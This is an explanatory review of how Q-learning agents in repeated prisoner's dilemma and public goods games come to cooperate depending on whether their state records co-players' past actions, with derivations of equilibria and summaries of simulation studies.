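# Other-regarding reinforcement learning: how learning from co-players' past actions affects cooperation

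## Social dilemmas, Q-learning and what an agent can observe

Other-regarding reinforcement learning models how agents that learn by trial and error come to cooperate or fail to. The agents play the same game repeatedly. Each one estimates the payoff of each possible action from experience and chooses its next move based partly on the other players' past actions. A self-regarding learner observes only its own past actions. Both kinds of learner use their own payoff as the reward, so "other-regarding" describes what an agent observes and does not imply goodwill.

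Much of this work belongs to evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread through populations. Its models have mostly relied on imitation learning, in which players copy the strategy of a neighbour with a higher payoff. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, object that people can usually see what others do but not their payoffs. A reinforcement learner does not need to know its neighbours' payoffs. The modeller must still decide what information the learner can use, and it is far from obvious that more information is better. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, describe the link between more information and more cooperation as a long-standing puzzle.

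### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, though all do better if all cooperate. The standard two-player case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each receives the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation payoff T and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S.

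The payoffs create a dilemma when T > R > P > S. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does: T instead of R against a cooperator, and P instead of S against a defector. But if both defect, each gets P, which is less than the R each would get if both cooperated. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

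Many studies of learning agents use a version with a single parameter, the dilemma strength b. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Zheng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses the payoffs below, and the last column gives their values for b = 0.2.

| Own action | Co-player's action | Own payoff | In terms of b | At b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | R | 1 | 1 |
| C | D | S | −b | −0.2 |
| D | C | T | 1 + b | 1.2 |
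| D | D | P | 0 | 0 |

A player who switches from cooperation to defection earns exactly b more, whatever the co-player does. The co-player's cooperation is worth 1 + b to the player. Cooperating therefore means giving up b so that the other player receives 1 + b, and as b grows, the amount given up becomes a larger share of the benefit.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of n players may contribute to a common pool, and in most models the contribution is either 0 (defect) or 1 (cooperate). The rules multiply the pool by a factor r and divide it equally among all members, contributors or not:

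payoff = (r/n) × (sum of all contributions) − own contribution

The synergy factor is the ratio r/n, each member's return per unit contributed, although *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for r itself. With five players and r = 3, the synergy factor is 0.6. A player who contributes 1 gets 0.6 back and so loses 0.4, regardless of what the others do. If all five contribute, each ends up with 5 × 0.6 − 1 = 2, and if nobody contributes, each has 0. A lone free-rider among four contributors gets 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. The dilemma exists when the synergy factor is below 1, so that contributing is a personal loss, and above 1/n, so that the group still gains.

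### Why repetition makes cooperation possible

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Repetition weakens this argument for defection because a player can use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces this point back to the game's origins. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play the game a hundred times in succession, and the pair did not defect in every round. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the report, distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games in which another round is always possible.

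If both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it, since the other player has no later round in which to respond. Their choices in the round before therefore cannot affect the last one, so they will defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument fails without a known last round, and the players' choices then depend on how much the future counts, which the discount factor γ (gamma) expresses as a number between 0 and 1. It can stand for the chance that the game continues or for the rate at which later payoffs lose value; the mathematics is nearly the same.

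Grim trigger, which Nash described, is the harshest way of using the past, because a player following it cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round. Against such a co-player, cooperating for ever earns R in every round, for a discounted total of R/(1 − γ). Defecting earns T once and P in every round afterwards, for a total of T + γP/(1 − γ). Cooperating is better when γ > (T − R)/(T − P), or b/(1 + b) in the one-parameter game. At b = 0.2 the threshold is only about 0.17, so even a rather short-sighted player has reason to cooperate. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) derives the same condition for two learners that observe both players' actions and have both learned grim trigger.

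### How Q-learning works

A reinforcement learner has to learn its rule from experience, rather than start with a fixed one like grim trigger. Most work on other-regarding learning uses Q-learning for this. The learner keeps a table with one row for each state and one column for each action, where a state is the information it uses to choose its next action. The entry Q(s, a) is its current estimate of the long-run value of taking action a in state s, which includes the immediate payoff and discounted future payoffs.

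Each round begins with a choice. With a small probability ε (epsilon), the exploration rate, the learner picks an action at random. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher entry in the row for its current state. This is the epsilon-greedy rule. The learner then receives its payoff π, finds itself in a new state s′, and corrects the one entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + γ × (highest Q in state s′)]

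The learning rate α sets how much weight the agent gives to new experience. Zheng and colleagues (2025) and Ku and colleagues both use α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 as typical values.

Suppose such a learner cooperates and receives a payoff of 1. Its entry for cooperating in the current state was 0.5, and the higher of the two entries for its new state is 0.8. This experience gives a new estimate of 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72. The learner adds nine tenths of the old estimate to one tenth of the new one, so the entry becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.72 = 0.622, and all other entries stay the same.

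Entries usually start at random values between 0 and 1, which can be far from their eventual values. Two players who cooperate for ever each earn a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If they keep cooperating, the relevant entry closes 1% of its remaining distance to 10 in each round, so it needs about 70 rounds to cover half of it.

Later payoffs affect a Q-table entry only through the next state, so the choice of state matters a lot. A learner with a single state adds the same future term whichever action it has just taken, so only the immediate payoffs can make its two entries differ. Against a co-player with a fixed strategy, those payoffs favour defection. If the state depends on the last round, cooperating may lead to a more valuable state than defecting does, and the learner's entries can come to reflect that.

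### What the state may hold

In a two-player game with a memory of one round, the state can contain the learner's own last action, the co-player's last action, both, or neither.

| State holds | Type of learner | Entries in the Q-table | Deterministic strategies it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Memoryless | 2 | 2: always cooperate, always defect |
| Own last action | Self-regarding | 4 | 4: the two above, repeat own action, alternate |
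| Co-player's last action | Other-regarding, co-player-only state | 4 | 4: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, its opposite |
| Both last actions | Other-regarding, joint state | 8 | 16: all of the above, win-stay, lose-shift, grim trigger and eight others |

All sixteen are memory-one strategies, which choose the next action based only on the last round's actions. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) represents such a strategy as four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the last round. The outcomes are ordered CC, CD, DC, DD, with the player's own action first. Tit-for-tat, which repeats the co-player's last action, is (1, 0, 1, 0), and grim trigger is (1, 0, 0, 0). Win-stay, lose-shift, or Pavlov, cooperates if both players did the same thing last round and otherwise defects, so it is (1, 0, 0,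 1).

Win-stay, lose-shift and grim trigger need the joint state because their replies depend on both players' previous actions. After a round in which the co-player defected, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if the player also defected and defects if the player cooperated. A learner that records only the co-player's action has one row for both situations and must treat them alike. It cannot represent grim trigger either, because after a round in which the co-player cooperated, grim trigger cooperates only if the player did too.

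Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift differ by a single digit, but they respond differently to mistakes. If two players with the same strategy have been cooperating and one defects by mistake, tit-for-tat players then take turns defecting, while grim trigger players both defect from then on. Win-stay, lose-shift players both defect for one round, then return to cooperation because they made the same move. Learners that explore make such mistakes by design. With ε = 0.01 and two actions, a learner randomly picks the action its table doesn't favor about once in 200 rounds.

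A state with less information is not always a handicap. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) sort strategies into the same four classes, which they call memory-0, self-reactive, reactive and memory-1. They prove that when a co-player reacts only to an agent's past moves, the agent always has a self-reactive strategy that is a best reply. The agent gains nothing by attending to the part of the history that the co-player ignores. However, the proof assumes that the co-player's strategy is fixed, so it does not cover two learners who adjust to each other.

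In groups, the modeller must also decide how much detail to record about the neighbours' actions. Recording each neighbour's action separately takes 16 states for four neighbours and 4,096 for twelve. Ku and colleagues record only how many neighbours cooperated, which takes 5 states for four neighbours and 13 for twelve. In the 2024 public goods model, Zheng and colleagues distinguish only three cases, according to whether cooperators among the four nearest neighbours outnumber defectors, equal them or are fewer.

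### Information and preferences

In biology and economics, "other-regarding" usually describes what someone wants. Dridi and Akçay's *Learning to Cooperate* (2017) defines other-regarding preferences as the motivation to increase the welfare of others, and models learners whose inner reward for an outcome can differ from the material payoff. Studies of games on networks have long used the term in the same way. In *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games* (2011), players maximise a mixture of their own and their neighbours' payoffs, which can range from pure selfishness through equal sharing to concern only for the others' income. *Competition between self- and other-regarding preferences in resolving social dilemmas* (2024) gives the neighbours' payoffs a weight u and the player's own a weight 1 − u.

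Such a preference changes the game itself. Suppose a player in the one-parameter prisoner's dilemma puts weight w on the co-player's payoff and 1 − w on its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is still worth 1, while defecting is worth (1 − w)(1 + b) − wb. Cooperating is therefore better when w exceeds b/(1 + 2b), which is one seventh at b = 0.2. The same threshold applies against a defector, so a player with a higher w does better by cooperating whatever the co-player does, and no longer faces a dilemma. Information, by contrast, leaves the payoffs unchanged. A learner that is other-regarding in the informational sense would still gain by defecting in any single round, and if it learns to cooperate, it does so because cooperation has come to look better over the long run.

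Whether an agent has a social motive can vary separately from whether its state records others' actions. In *Incorporating social payoff into reinforcement learning promotes cooperation*, Fan, Song and colleagues add a social payoff to the reward of self-regarding Q-learners, so their agents have a social motive but no record of others' actions in the state.

The informational sense of "other-regarding" is recent. In July 2024, Zheng and colleagues used "self-regarding setup" for the common design in which the state holds only the player's own last action, and contrasted it with designs that include "environmental information". Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) appear to have been the first in this literature to call the alternative other-regarding, in *Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, an October paper on games in overlapping groups. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already used such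 a design, without the label, in *Emergence of anti-coordinated patterns in snowdrift game by reinforcement learning*. They combined a player's own last action with the number of neighbours who cooperated, in a milder dilemma where the best reply is to do the opposite of one's co-player.

### What a payoff reveals

In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, a learner can infer its co-player's action from its own payoff, because the four payoffs are all different and each corresponds to exactly one pair of actions. At b = 0.2, a player who receives 1.2 must have defected against a cooperator, and one who receives −0.2 must have cooperated with a defector. A learner whose state is its own last payoff therefore has the same information as one whose state is the joint state, the last actions of both players.

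The name "win-stay, lose-shift" describes the strategy in terms of payoffs. The player repeats an action that brought R or T and changes one that brought S or P. A player can follow this rule without seeing the co-player's move, and it leads to the same choices as the definition in terms of both actions.

Every Q-learner uses its payoff to update an entry in its table. The important difference between learners is whether the payoff also enters the state. A memoryless or self-regarding learner uses the payoff only for the update, so its next move is the same whether the co-player has just cooperated or defected, unless the update changes which entry is higher.

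Observing payoffs differs from observing actions only when payoffs are noisy, when there are more than two players, or when some actions stay hidden. Noise has to be fairly large to matter, because a player knows its own move and only needs to tell R from S or T from P. In the one-parameter game, the payoffs in each pair differ by 1 + b. Larger groups are a harder problem. In the five-player example above, a contributor whose payoff is 0.8 can work out that (0.8 + 1)/0.6 = 3 members contributed, including itself, but not who the other two were. It can therefore respond to the number of contributors but can't single out a free-rider. An action may also have no effect on a player's own payoff, as when a co-player cheats somebody else.

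Researchers disagree about what learners need in order to cooperate. Some hold that agents must observe their co-players' actions, while others hold that agents need only their own payoffs. A third group holds that, because co-players are also learning, an agent must infer and influence how they learn. The main points of dispute are whether more information produces more cooperation, whether cooperation lasts once learners reach it, and whether people learn in this way at all.

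## The case for observing co-players in two-player games

The case for observing co-players is that it lets a learner retaliate. Defection brings no later penalty unless the co-player responds to it, and a learner can respond only if its state includes some information about what its co-player did. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) raise this point against models of memoryless learners in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Such learners sometimes cooperate, but they cannot learn to punish, so nothing deters a player from exploiting them. Punishment gives a defecting player a reason to stop by leaving it worse off.

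The full claim is that a learner must record both players' last actions, because strategies that stably reward cooperation and punish defection cannot be represented with a smaller state.

The earliest evidence comes from experiments in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996). Most work on reinforcement learning at the time dealt with a single agent, or with several agents whose interests coincided or were directly opposed. In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. Sandholm and Crites let Q-learners play against a fixed tit-for-tat player and against other Q-learners, and varied how many past rounds a learner could use and how long it explored. They also compared lookup tables with small recurrent neural networks, which can in principle retain information from any earlier round.

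Every learner found the best reply to tit-for-tat. Learners had much more trouble playing each other, since each was adapting to a co-player that was also learning. Those that had longer histories, used lookup tables and explored for longer did best. This supports the view that history helps, but the states included both players' past moves, so the experiments test the effect of remembering more of both players' moves, not the effect of observing the co-player's moves alone. They also don't explain why history should help. Later researchers addressed that question by working out which strategies two such learners can settle on.

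### The equilibria of two joint-state learners

In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda assume that the players take turns learning. One player keeps its strategy fixed while the other learns the best reply to it, and then they swap roles. If both use the same strategy and it is the best reply to itself, neither player changes strategy, and the pair has reached a symmetric equilibrium.

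Usui and Ueda check all sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies. For each one, they assume the co-player uses it and compute the long-run value of cooperating and of defecting after each of the four possible outcomes. The strategy passes if it always prescribes the action with the higher value.

Always defect is a best reply to itself at every discount factor. Against a co-player that always defects, cooperating lowers a player's immediate payoff by b and changes nothing later. Grim trigger is a best reply to itself when γ exceeds (T − R)/(T − P), the threshold derived in the previous section. That threshold comes from the choice after mutual cooperation. The other three outcomes add no condition because a grim co-player defects after all of them, so the best reply is to defect as well.

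For win-stay, lose-shift, suppose both players have just cooperated. If the learner keeps cooperating, its total is again R/(1 − γ). If it defects, it earns T in that round, P in the next, when both players defect, and R in every round after that, for a total of T + γP + γ²R/(1 − γ).

These two plans differ only in the first two rounds. Defecting gains T − R immediately and loses R − P one round later, so cooperating is better when γ > (T − R)/(R − P). The same comparison applies after mutual defection, because a win-stay, lose-shift co-player cooperates then too. If only one player defected in the previous round, the co-player will defect, and the learner does best to defect too so that both can cooperate in the next round.

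In the one-parameter game, the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift is b, so at b = 0.2 it is 0.2, compared with 0.167 for grim trigger. Win-stay, lose-shift requires slightly more patience because its punishment lasts only one round. With γ = 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 10 against either strategy. A single defection followed by the best possible play is worth 9.3 against win-stay, lose-shift and 1.2 against grim trigger.

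The table sets these two strategies beside the six that a learner can hold in a smaller state.

| Strategy | Smallest state that can hold it | Best reply to itself | At b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Nothing | Always | Any γ |
| Always cooperate | Nothing | Never | Never |
| Repeat own action | Own last action | Never | Never |
| Alternate | Own last action | Never | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | Co-player's last action | Only in a tie | γ = 0.167 exactly |
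| Opposite of tit-for-tat | Co-player's last action | Never | Never |
| Grim trigger | Both last actions | γ > (T − R)/(T − P) | γ > 0.167 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Both last actions | γ > (T − R)/(R − P) | γ > 0.2 |

The best argument for the joint state is that, apart from a tie at one exact value of γ, the only equilibrium strategy that fits into a smaller state is to always defect. However, Usui and Ueda's result covers only deterministic strategies, and only pairs in which both players use the same one. They leave open whether two players using different strategies can also be in equilibrium.

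Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, find the same two cooperative equilibria without assuming that the players take turns. They model both Q-tables as one system that changes over time, and prove that a pair of strategies is stable if every action it prescribes is strictly better than the alternative. In their donation game, a cooperator pays a cost to give its co-player a larger benefit. Grim trigger is stable when γ exceeds cost/benefit, and win-stay, lose-shift is stable when γ exceeds cost/(benefit − cost). The one-parameter prisoner's dilemma is a donation game with cost b and benefit 1 + b, so the thresholds are again b/(1 + b) and b.

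Geng and colleagues add that grim trigger becomes unstable when γ is large and exploration is rare, whereas win-stay, lose-shift remains stable and their simulated learners reliably reach it. Grim trigger probably becomes unstable because a very patient player stuck in mutual defection can gain by trying to cooperate. If its co-player happens to explore in the same round, the pair begins another long run of cooperation.

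A learner must also discover the best reply from experience, which is difficult against grim trigger. Usui and Ueda ran Q-learners against fixed co-players with the payoffs T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. Against win-stay, lose-shift, where the threshold is 2/3, they learned win-stay, lose-shift at γ = 0.9 and always defect at γ = 0.2, as predicted. Against grim trigger, where the threshold is 2/5, they learned grim trigger even at γ = 0.2, when they should have learned to defect.

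This happened because a grim co-player never cooperates again after the first defection. The learner experienced the payoff from defecting on a cooperator only once, and with a learning rate of 0.2, that moved the table entry only a fifth of the way to its new estimate. When Usui and Ueda made the grim player err in 1% of rounds, cooperation could restart, so the learner gained enough experience of both actions and learned to always defect, as the theory predicts.

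### Why tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium

Tit-for-tat is the most famous way of rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. It depends only on the co-player's last action, so its failure matters for the claim that learners need the joint state.

Suppose the co-player plays tit-for-tat. Its next move copies the learner's last action, so the co-player's own last action does not affect what follows. The learner's best reply can depend on the learner's own last action, but it need not depend on the co-player's. Tit-for-tat does depend on the co-player's last action, so it can be a best reply to itself only if the learner is indifferent between the actions tit-for-tat prescribes.

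In the one-parameter game, the best reply does not even depend on the learner's own last action. Cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by b now and raises it by 1 + b in the next round by making the co-player cooperate. If γ(1 + b) is greater than b, the learner should always cooperate, and if it is smaller, the learner should always defect. The loss and gain cancel only at γ = b/(1 + b), where every strategy does equally well, including tit-for-tat. With other payoffs, there can be a middle range of γ in which the best reply is to repeat or reverse one's own last action, still ignoring what the co-player did.

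Playing tit-for-tat lowers the learner's payoff after a mistake. Suppose b = 0.2, γ = 0.9, and the learner has just defected while its tit-for-tat co-player cooperated. If the learner also plays tit-for-tat, the two take turns defecting, and the learner's discounted total is about 4.6. If it cooperates from now on, it gets −0.2 once and then 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 8.8.

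A learner facing tit-for-tat at this discount factor will therefore learn to cooperate unconditionally. This isn't stable either, because the best reply to unconditional cooperation is to defect. Two tit-for-tat players could keep cooperating if they never made mistakes, and neither could gain by changing strategy. But learners make mistakes when they explore, so they learn that tit-for-tat responds poorly to mistakes.

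Two further results from Geng and colleagues weaken the claim that a learner must see both players' actions. In one model, agents learned to choose among strategies, each defined by its probabilities of cooperating after the co-player cooperates and after the co-player defects. These strategies need only the co-player's last action. The population moved from always defect to tit-for-tat, then to generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection. It then cycled among generous tit-for-tat, always cooperate and the opposite of tit-for-tat, while cooperation stayed close to 100%. So agents that judge a strategy by its long-run payoff can sustain cooperation without tracking both players' actions.

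In the other model, agents saw only the condition of a shared environment. Mutual cooperation kept the environment productive or restored it, and any defection degraded it. The condition therefore showed whether both players had cooperated in the last round, which is all the information grim trigger requires. Agents that began by defecting learned to cooperate in both the productive and the degraded environment. This equilibrium requires cooperation to be sufficiently more valuable in the productive environment, so the agents had a reason to cooperate that the plain prisoner's dilemma lacks. Even so, a learner may not have to see its co-player's actions if something else it observes depends on them.

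### From defection to cooperation with a shared table

The equilibrium results show that two learners can sustain cooperation once they have found it, but not that they will find it, since always defecting is also an equilibrium. Bertrand and colleagues prove that learners who begin by always defecting can end up playing win-stay, lose-shift.

Concern about pricing software motivated Bertrand and colleagues. Sellers who cooperate keep prices high at their customers' expense, and economists have found simulated Q-learners doing this by punishing price cuts. They also cite evidence from Germany's retail petrol market, where pricing software raised profit margins only when several competitors used it.

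Their players condition on both players' last actions and use self-play, which means that a single Q-table chooses the moves for both. At the start, the table favours defection after every outcome, and both players have just defected. The proof then requires the initial values of cooperation to be "optimistic enough". In the one-parameter game the conditions are:

- the value of cooperating after mutual defection lies between 0 and γ/(1 − γ²);
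- the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation lies between γ/(1 − γ²) and 1/(1 − γ);
- the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation is higher than the value of defecting after mutual defection.

The limits correspond to three ways of playing. Permanent mutual defection is worth 0, and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9. Alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, starting with defection, is worth γ/(1 − γ²), or about 4.74 at the same γ.

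Without exploration, the only table entry that changes while both players defect is the value of defecting after mutual defection. Mutual defection earns nothing, so this value shrinks towards 0 until it falls below the optimistic value of cooperating in the same situation.

Both players then cooperate after mutual defection. They still defect after mutual cooperation, because defection still has the higher value there in the table. Bertrand and colleagues use the term "lose-shift" for this strategy of cooperating only after mutual defection. It makes the players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Each cycle lowers the value of defecting after mutual cooperation towards 4.74. The value of cooperating started above that level, so the value of defecting eventually falls below it.

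From then on, the players cooperate after mutual cooperation and after mutual defection. They still defect after the two mismatched outcomes, because the entries for those outcomes have not changed. This strategy is win-stay, lose-shift. The value of mutual cooperation rises towards 10, making the choice to cooperate increasingly secure.

The table shows how quickly this can happen when b = 0.2, γ = 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1 and the initial values satisfy the conditions.

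| Entry in the Q-table | At the start | After 51 rounds | After 59 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect after mutual defection | 5.00 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Cooperate after mutual defection | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.30 |
| Defect after mutual cooperation | 7.00 | 7.00 | 5.81 |
| Cooperate after mutual cooperation | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Strategy | Always defect | Lose-shift | Win-stay, lose-shift |

The number of rounds is roughly proportional to 1/α, so a learner with half the learning rate takes about twice as long.

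Less optimistic players never try cooperating after mutual defection if they initially value it below 0. If the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation starts below 4.74, they can stay in lose-shift and cooperate only every other round. The usual initial values, between 0 and 1, are below this second threshold. In the runs Bertrand and colleagues show, players whose initial values broke one of the conditions did not reach win-stay, lose-shift.

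When the programmer cannot easily choose suitable values, they suggest training the table on random play first. At b = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, this gives defection a value of 6 and cooperation a value of 5.8 after every outcome. The 5.8 is above the upper limit for cooperating after mutual defection, but players who start from these values still pass through lose-shift to win-stay, lose-shift. The conditions are therefore sufficient for cooperation, but not all of them are necessary.

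### Exploration and neural networks

In this proof, the players learn to cooperate because of their optimistic initial values, and exploration is a disturbance. Bertrand and colleagues first bound the probability that the players make more than a given number of exploratory moves. Each update can change a table entry by at most an amount proportional to the learning rate. If exploration is rare and the learning rate is small, exploratory moves therefore cannot push the entries far from the path they would follow without exploration.

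The theorem's result holds with any desired probability below 1, provided that the learning and exploration rates are small enough. A higher probability requires a smaller learning rate. Exploration must also be rare enough that win-stay, lose-shift remains a best reply to itself.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's account of it. It guarantees that the players reach either lose-shift or win-stay, lose-shift, and Bertrand and colleagues count both as cooperative. But two lose-shift players cooperate only half the time. Players who continue to explore are also not guaranteed to keep a cooperative strategy once they reach it.

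The experiments fit the theory. Bertrand and colleagues used γ = 0.6 and payoffs equivalent to b = 0.125, and ran 100 trials of 2,000 rounds for each combination of learning and exploration rates. Cooperation was more likely when both rates were small. At an exploration rate of 0.2, no trial reached cooperation.

They also replaced the table with a small neural network (deep Q-learning). They first trained the network for 500 iterations against a random player, which produced an agent that always defected. The agent then played against a copy of itself while its exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01. It first learned to cooperate after rounds in which only its co-player had defected, then also after mutual defection, and then also after mutual cooperation. Around iteration 6,000, it went back to defecting when only its co-player had defected, which completed win-stay, lose-shift. The agents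 followed this course across several random seeds, so the result does not depend on storing values in a table. However, these experiments kept the proof's most important assumption.

### The shared table as the main limit

Both players in the proof use the same Q-table, so they switch from defection to cooperation in the same round, and without exploration neither ever cooperates with a defector. Players with separate tables would seldom switch together. The first to cooperate after mutual defection would probably meet a defector and receive −b instead of 1, which could lower its estimate of the value of cooperating before the other player switched.

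Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proof needs the shared table, and cite simulations of separate learners as evidence that cooperation can emerge without it. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) studied two such learners that each conditioned on both players' last actions. The final rate of cooperation was as high as 80% when the learners gave future rewards a lot of weight, explored rarely and learned slowly.

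Random fluctuations in the learning process accounted for about half of that rate. A learner updates its estimates from individual rounds rather than averages, and the resulting noise can move a pair of learners out of defection. Bertrand and colleagues describe the players in these simulations as switching among several strategies while playing win-stay, lose-shift most of the time, which is a weaker result than convergence to a single strategy. Barfuss and Meylahn also found a trade-off between making cooperation likely and reaching it in a reasonable time.

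### Where separate learners cooperate

*Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of when two separate learners cooperate. Each player had a Q-table indexed by the joint state, with initial values near zero rather than the optimistic initial values that the proof requires. Ding and colleagues set b = 0.2, varied the learning rate and the discount factor, and averaged the results over 50 runs. In each run they discarded the first four million rounds, during which they lowered the exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.01.

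Cooperation fell into three regions, depending on the players' learning rate and discount factor. It was high when the learning rate was low and the discount factor high, meaning that players kept most of their past experience and cared about the future. Players who forgot quickly and cared little about the future always defected. Players who kept their experience but cared little about the future cooperated at a low level.

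Ding and colleagues identified the strategies by measuring how often each outcome followed every other outcome. They examined four combinations of the learning rate and the discount factor in detail.

| Learning rate α | Discount factor γ | Cooperation | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | High | Both play win-stay, lose-shift |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Boundary between high and none | Players often tolerate a defection, but rarely recover from mutual defection |
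| 0.9 | 0.5 | None | Both always defect |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Low | Mostly mutual defection, with brief returns to cooperation |

In the region of high cooperation, the players showed the pattern that defines win-stay, lose-shift. After one defected alone, both defected once and then cooperated again. Usui and Ueda's equilibrium, Bertrand and colleagues' proof and these simulations therefore all lead to the same strategy under different assumptions about how the players learn.

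Near the boundary, players tolerated more exploitation, and their partners took advantage by defecting more often. This was almost the only part of the map where one player earned noticeably more than the other. Ding and colleagues see such tolerance as a sign that cooperation is about to break down.

They also derived an approximate boundary for the region of high cooperation. A player whose partner has just exploited it can retaliate once and return to mutual cooperation, which is worth γ/(1 − γ), or keep cooperating while the partner defects in every other round, which is worth (1 − γb)/(1 − γ²). At b = 0.2, retaliation is worth more when γ is above about 0.57.

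This threshold is much higher than 0.2, the discount factor at which win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium. Between these two values, the learners could sustain cooperation by playing win-stay, lose-shift, but they do not reliably learn to do so. In a best-reply calculation, the co-player already punishes defection, but learners must first learn that punishing is worthwhile.

The other part of the boundary is a learning rate, which Ding and colleagues put at α = b/(1 + b − γ²), or about 0.51 at γ = 0.9. They derived it by finding the rate at which one unexpected defection from a tolerant partner would make an exploiter indifferent between defecting and cooperating. The formula matches their simulations well, but the reasoning behind it is less convincing. Taken alone, the calculation implies that faster learners give up exploitation more readily, yet the simulations show high cooperation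 among slower learners.

Retaliation also does not easily explain why players cooperate at all in the region of low cooperation. At γ = 0.1 and b = 0.2, they sometimes cooperate even though neither grim trigger nor win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium. So some cooperation among learners must have another cause, even when they can see everything their co-player does.

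## The case for observing co-players in groups and populations

Retaliation is harder in a group than in a pair. A player who responds to free-riding by withholding its own contribution also punishes the members who contributed, and they may then withhold theirs. In a public goods game, a player cannot tell from its payoff who the free-rider was. Learners in a group therefore need either a way to reward or punish particular players, or enough members who respond to the group's behaviour in the same way.

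Models differ in how learners use what they observe. Some learners respond to the number of neighbours who contributed. Others choose partners based on those partners' past actions, or treat strangers according to their public reputation.

### A public goods game on a hypergraph

Li and colleagues study learners who respond to the number of contributors. Their players occupy a square lattice, a grid on which everyone has four nearest neighbours. Each player starts a public goods game with its four neighbours and joins the four games they start, so everyone takes part in five games of five players each.

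An ordinary network cannot represent this arrangement, because each link joins exactly two players. Ten links among five players could mean that they all play one game together or that they play ten separate games in pairs. Alvarez-Rodriguez, Battiston and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks* that links suit two-player games but not games in larger groups. A hypergraph replaces links with hyperedges, each of which can join any number of players.

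In Li and colleagues' model, each game is a hyperedge with five members. Two adjacent players share two games, one started by each, so each can respond to what the other does.

Using a hypergraph does not in itself favour cooperation. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues show that a public goods game on a hypergraph with groups of equal size can follow the standard equations for a well-mixed population, in which any player may meet any other. Any advantage for cooperation must come from something else, such as the layout of the lattice or how players learn.

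The learner's state combines its own last action with the number of other members who contributed, from zero to four. This gives ten states and, with two actions, a Q-table of twenty entries. The state extends the joint state from the two-player game to a group, but it records only how many co-players contributed, not which ones.

All five members act in a game, but only the player who started it updates its Q-table, so each player learns from one of the five games it takes part in. This keeps the model simple, because the payoff comes from the same four neighbours whose actions the state records. But the player doesn't learn how its contributions affect its payoffs in its neighbours' games.

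### Two jumps in cooperation

Li and colleagues find that cooperation rises in two abrupt jumps as the synergy factor increases. It is absent below about 0.534, moderate from there to about 0.803, and high above that. When players instead imitate neighbours with higher payoffs, cooperation appears only at about 0.96.

Imitators begin to cooperate only at a synergy factor of 0.96, where a contributor loses just 0.04 of each unit it contributes. The Q-learners begin to cooperate at 0.534, even though a contributor then loses 0.466 of each unit.

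They also leave a wide range in which cooperation would benefit everyone but does not appear. With five players, everyone gains from full contribution once the synergy factor exceeds 0.2. At 0.5, for example, full contribution would give each player 1.5 per round, but the learners free-ride and get nothing.

### Deriving the first jump

The first threshold comes from comparing two ways of playing. In one, everybody free-rides for ever and earns 0. In the other, two neighbours take turns contributing while the rest of the group free-rides.

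Write g for the synergy factor. A player who contributes alone earns g − 1, which is negative. In the next round it free-rides while its partner contributes, and earns g. Repeating these two rounds for ever gives a discounted total of

(g − 1 + γg) / (1 − γ²)

This is better than permanent free-riding when g − 1 + γg is above 0, or

g > 1/(1 + γ)

At γ = 0.9, the threshold for g is 0.526. With g = 0.55, the player loses 0.45 in one round and gains 0.55 in the next, which is worth 0.495 after discounting, so taking turns is better than permanent free-riding. With g = 0.5, the player loses 0.5 for a discounted gain of 0.45, so permanent free-riding is better.

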